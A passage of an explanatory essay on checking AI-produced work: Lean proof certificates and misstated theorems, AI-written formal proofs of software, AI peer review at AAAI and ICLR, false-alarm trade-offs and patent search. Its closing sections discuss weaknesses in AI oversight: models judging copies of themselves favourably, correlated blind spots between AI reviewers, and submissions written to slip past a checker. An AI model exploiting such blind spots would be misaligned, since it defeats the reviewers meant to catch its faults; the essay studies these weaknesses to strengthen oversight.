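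Some shortcuts in Lean also weaken the guarantee. Users can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which leaves everything built on that step unproved. Another command uses the compiler for part of the checking, so users also have to trust the compiler, a much larger program. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes both shortcuts, and software can search for them automatically.

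### Whether the statement says what its author meant

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person has to confirm that this is the theorem the paper describes. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody could prove it.

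A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose somebody tries to fix the example by requiring a to be greater than zero, but types "less than zero". No natural number is negative, so the statement now covers no cases. Lean will accept a very short proof of it, but the result is what noze calls "a theorem that is true and off target", because it has nothing to do with Fermat.

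A mathematician who knows Lean can check a two-line statement in a minute, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. To be sure what it proved, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena reported no known careful check of the hardest ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a random slip would probably have made the theorem false. But that is not good evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

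For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code proves something other than the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of a commutative algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries, so the computer check doesn't establish the main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Buzzard sees no reason to expect the remaining papers to fail such checks, but when he wrote in November, nobody had systematically checked them.

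Reading statements is still much less work than reading proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude had written in 11 days. The theorem can be stated in one line. The proof has 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), and reading it at one second per line would take about 3,600 hours.

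Proof checking saves less human work when the statement being proved is complicated. Succinct, a cryptography company, used Claude to check the proofs in a technical paper. Most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds, according to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. For a full cryptographic protocol, a person may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean. The company still found this much easier than checking every argument by hand, and displaying each formal statement beside its English version helped.

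A proof checker also can't check whether a theorem is new or interesting, or whether its authors have treated earlier work fairly. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that in August 2026 mathematicians accused OpenAI of breaking academic norms in earlier results. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and would make small updates to the paper. A journal with 722 correct papers and room for 50 would still need mathematicians to choose which to publish.

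### Proofs about software

Programmers have long looked for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can miss a crash that only a rare input triggers. There are about 10²⁴¹ possible inputs of 100 bytes, so no fuzzer can try them all.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to turn fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries into proofs. Each fuzz test contained a program that fed inputs to part of a library. Claude converted the test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make this program fail, and then proved it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude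 found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The guarantee covers 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the program will finish normally at each one, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee doesn't cover larger inputs or functions that the tests never call. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. The more widely used x86 chips are harder to model, but Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have published a proof for one complete x86 program.

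A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. For example, a tax program that charges everyone twice the correct amount would pass a check for crashes. To rule out such errors, someone has to state what the right answer is. Anthropic also did this in one case, proving that the Linux version of the compression program zlib follows its published standard.

Checking a general property, such as "this program never crashes", takes almost no human work. The property means the same for every program, so a person can check the wording once and apply it to thousands of submissions. A specific property, such as "this program calculates tax correctly", needs a new statement for each program, and somebody who knows tax law has to read it. Reviewers then check the specification instead of the code.

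Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification has become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easy to produce. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their example supports it. Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked a Claude model to formalise some of the company's code, and it produced 16 changes that fixed bugs. The fixes were useful, but they didn't establish that the rest of the code was correct, because nobody had defined what "correct" meant.

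### Tests, references and data

An ordinary test checks only particular cases. If a shop's program should take 10 percent off, a test might confirm that a $50 item costs $45. A faulty program that takes $5 off every item would also pass. When the same AI system writes the program and its tests, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in both, so a reviewer with little time may be better off reading the tests than the code.

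Property-based tests cover more cases by checking a general rule on many generated inputs, for example that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an AI agent that works out such rules from the code and tests them. It found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas. The agent could guess a rule that the developers never intended, and the researchers checked its findings extensively by hand before reporting them.

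Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that automated tools rarely detect bugs that break a program's intended rules without crashing it. Anthropic compared four ways of using AI to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. But someone then has to check whether each report is right. In an early update on its search for flaws in open-source software, Anthropic reported that its model had found 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6 percent as real flaws, but only 62.4 percent as high or critical. If each assessment took four hours, the remaining 4,450 would take eleven people a year.

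Checks of references and data guarantee less, but they cost very little. Software can look up every citation in a paper for a few cents, as Russinovich and colleagues did, though a person still has to read the source to check whether it supports the claim. Some data errors are just as easy to catch. In 2016 Nicholas Brown and James Heathers published a test for impossible averages. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average cannot be 3.47, because whole numbers cannot add up to 69.4. A journal could run this test on every submission that reports suitable data. It would catch typing errors and careless fabrication, but not invented numbers that add up.

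### An AI review for every paper

The AI reviews at AAAI's 2026 conference are the largest trial of AI judgement in peer review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe a system that examined each paper in five stages, covering problem framing, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews cost under a dollar per paper.

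The system gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers, so it added to what people had to read. If three people each spent ten minutes reading each of the 22,977 AI reviews, the total would be almost 11,500 hours.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each rating one human or AI review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine questions, with the biggest lead, 0.67 points, in identifying technical errors. But they dwelled more on minor issues and made more technical errors of their own. About 54 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not.

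These ratings are probably biased in the AI's favor. Participation was voluntary, and authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors may resent a human reviewer who gave them a low score, and the AI gave no scores. Authors also supplied 65 percent of the ratings of human reviews but 29 percent of the ratings of AI reviews, so any resentment would have lowered the average rating of human reviews more.

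About 47 percent of reviewers agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have had trouble catching, and 49 percent agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said the AI had changed their view of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also measured how often the full system detected faults, compared with a single request to review the paper. They had an AI model insert 783 faults, one at a time, into papers from the previous year's conference.

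| Where the fault was | Found by a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All faults | 43% | 64% |

The full system did much better than a single request, but it still missed more than a third of the faults. It was weakest on significance, which was also the most common complaint in respondents' written comments. The specialised stage had found 53 percent of the faults in that category, so some were lost when the system condensed its findings into one review. No human reviewers took the test, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better. The researchers also did not report how many sound passages the system criticised, which matters because a reviewer who objected to everything would score well.

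AI can also help human reviewers write better reviews instead of writing its own. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, published in 2026 as *A large-scale randomized study of large language model feedback in peer review*. An AI system read more than 20,000 reviews and privately suggested improvements, for instance where a criticism was too vague for the authors to act on. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators generally preferred them in blind comparisons. The suggestions had no significant effect on which papers the conference accepted.

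This is better evidence that AI changed reviewers' behavior than the AAAI survey, because assignment was random. But a clearer review doesn't necessarily catch more faults, and revising one takes time. This kind of help improves the work of reviewers with time to spare, so it is of little use to a conference short of reviewer hours.

### Fewer alarms or fewer misses

An automated reviewer can report only high-confidence problems, or everything that looks suspicious. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Recall, or detection rate, is the share of all faults that it finds. Raising one usually lowers the other.

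Suppose an AI reviewer checks 1,000 code changes, 100 of them faulty, and an engineer needs ten minutes to assess each report.

| Setting | Faults found | False alarms | Engineers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 15 | 12.5 hours |
| Suspicious | 85 | 400 | 81 hours |

The suspicious setting finds 25 more faults, at about 2.7 hours each. That time is well spent if each fault could expose customers' data, but hard to justify if most are cosmetic. But engineers who find that more than four in five reports are wrong may stop reading them, and the extra faults would then get through anyway.

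OpenAI designed its AI code reviewer to limit false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (December 2025) argues that engineers will ignore or switch off a tool that often raises false alarms. OpenAI also let the reviewer explore the whole project and run code, because many faults can't be seen in the changed lines alone. Engineers changed their code in response to about half of the reviewer's comments.

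That figure measures precision and doesn't account for the bugs the reviewer missed. The choice makes sense for everyday bugs when people also review the code, but less sense if the AI is the only reviewer or if the concern is rare, deliberate sabotage. A company could run the same tool at two settings, flagging only likely bugs in routine changes and anything suspicious in the few changes that affect passwords or payments.

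### AI search at the patent office

Overworked patent examiners often miss the earlier document that would defeat an application. Since 2022, US examiners have had an AI tool that searches for similar documents. In October 2025, the patent office also began a pilot that let applicants pay for an automated search before an examiner took up their application. The applicant receives a ranked list of up to ten documents and can narrow the claims or abandon the application, but doesn't have to respond.

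Reading ten documents takes much less time than searching millions, and an applicant who gives up early saves the examiner the whole review. But a rejection needs more than a list of documents. In the hose-clamp case, the examiner had both earlier patents and still lost for lack of a reason to combine them.

No published study appears to have measured whether these tools lead to fewer wrongly granted patents. Applicants volunteer for the pilot, so they may differ from those who don't. The office could measure the effect by running the search on a random half of new applications and comparing later decisions with those of the European Patent Office. Examiners would need the same number of hours for both halves. If the office cuts their time because the tool makes them faster, it may decide more applications but lose the gain in quality.

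### Who checks the checker

Naito objects to AI reviewers because somebody must check them too. Proof assistants need little such checking because experts can examine the kernel once and rely on it for every later proof, so the work doesn't grow with the number of submissions. An AI reviewer needs repeated checks because its detection rate can change with each new model and each new kind of submission. Without repeating every review, people can recheck a random sample and test the AI reviewer on submissions with planted faults.

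Adding a second AI reviewer is a tempting alternative. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults. The share that gets past both is

10% × share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses

Suppose two automated checks each miss 10 percent of faulty submissions, and a submission is accepted only if it passes both. Of 1,000 faulty submissions, the first check misses 100. If the checks' mistakes are independent, the second misses 10 of those on average, but if they have the same blind spots, it misses all 100.

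AI models share many mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how often models give the same wrong answers, after adjusting for each model's accuracy. The mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, which is a problem for a company that has one copy of a model review another copy's code.

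Kim and colleagues found much the same in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so a second AI reviewer from another company may still make the same mistakes as the first.

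Both studies mainly used multiple-choice questions and models that are now outdated. Missing a flaw in a long proof or program is a different kind of mistake, and two reviewers may overlap more or less in the flaws they miss. An institution can measure this overlap by giving both reviewers the same work with planted faults. If each misses 50 out of 500 faults and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about five of the same faults. If they both miss the same 30, then 6 percent of faults get past the pair, and the second reviewer has caught only 20 of the 50 that the first missed.

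A second check is more likely to catch what the first missed if it is of a different kind. A test that runs the program doesn't depend on whether an AI reviewer understood it, and the AAAI survey suggests that people and AI overlook different things. Submitters can also learn to write for whichever checker an institution uses, so the checker's detection rate may be lower on submissions designed to pass than on ordinary ones.
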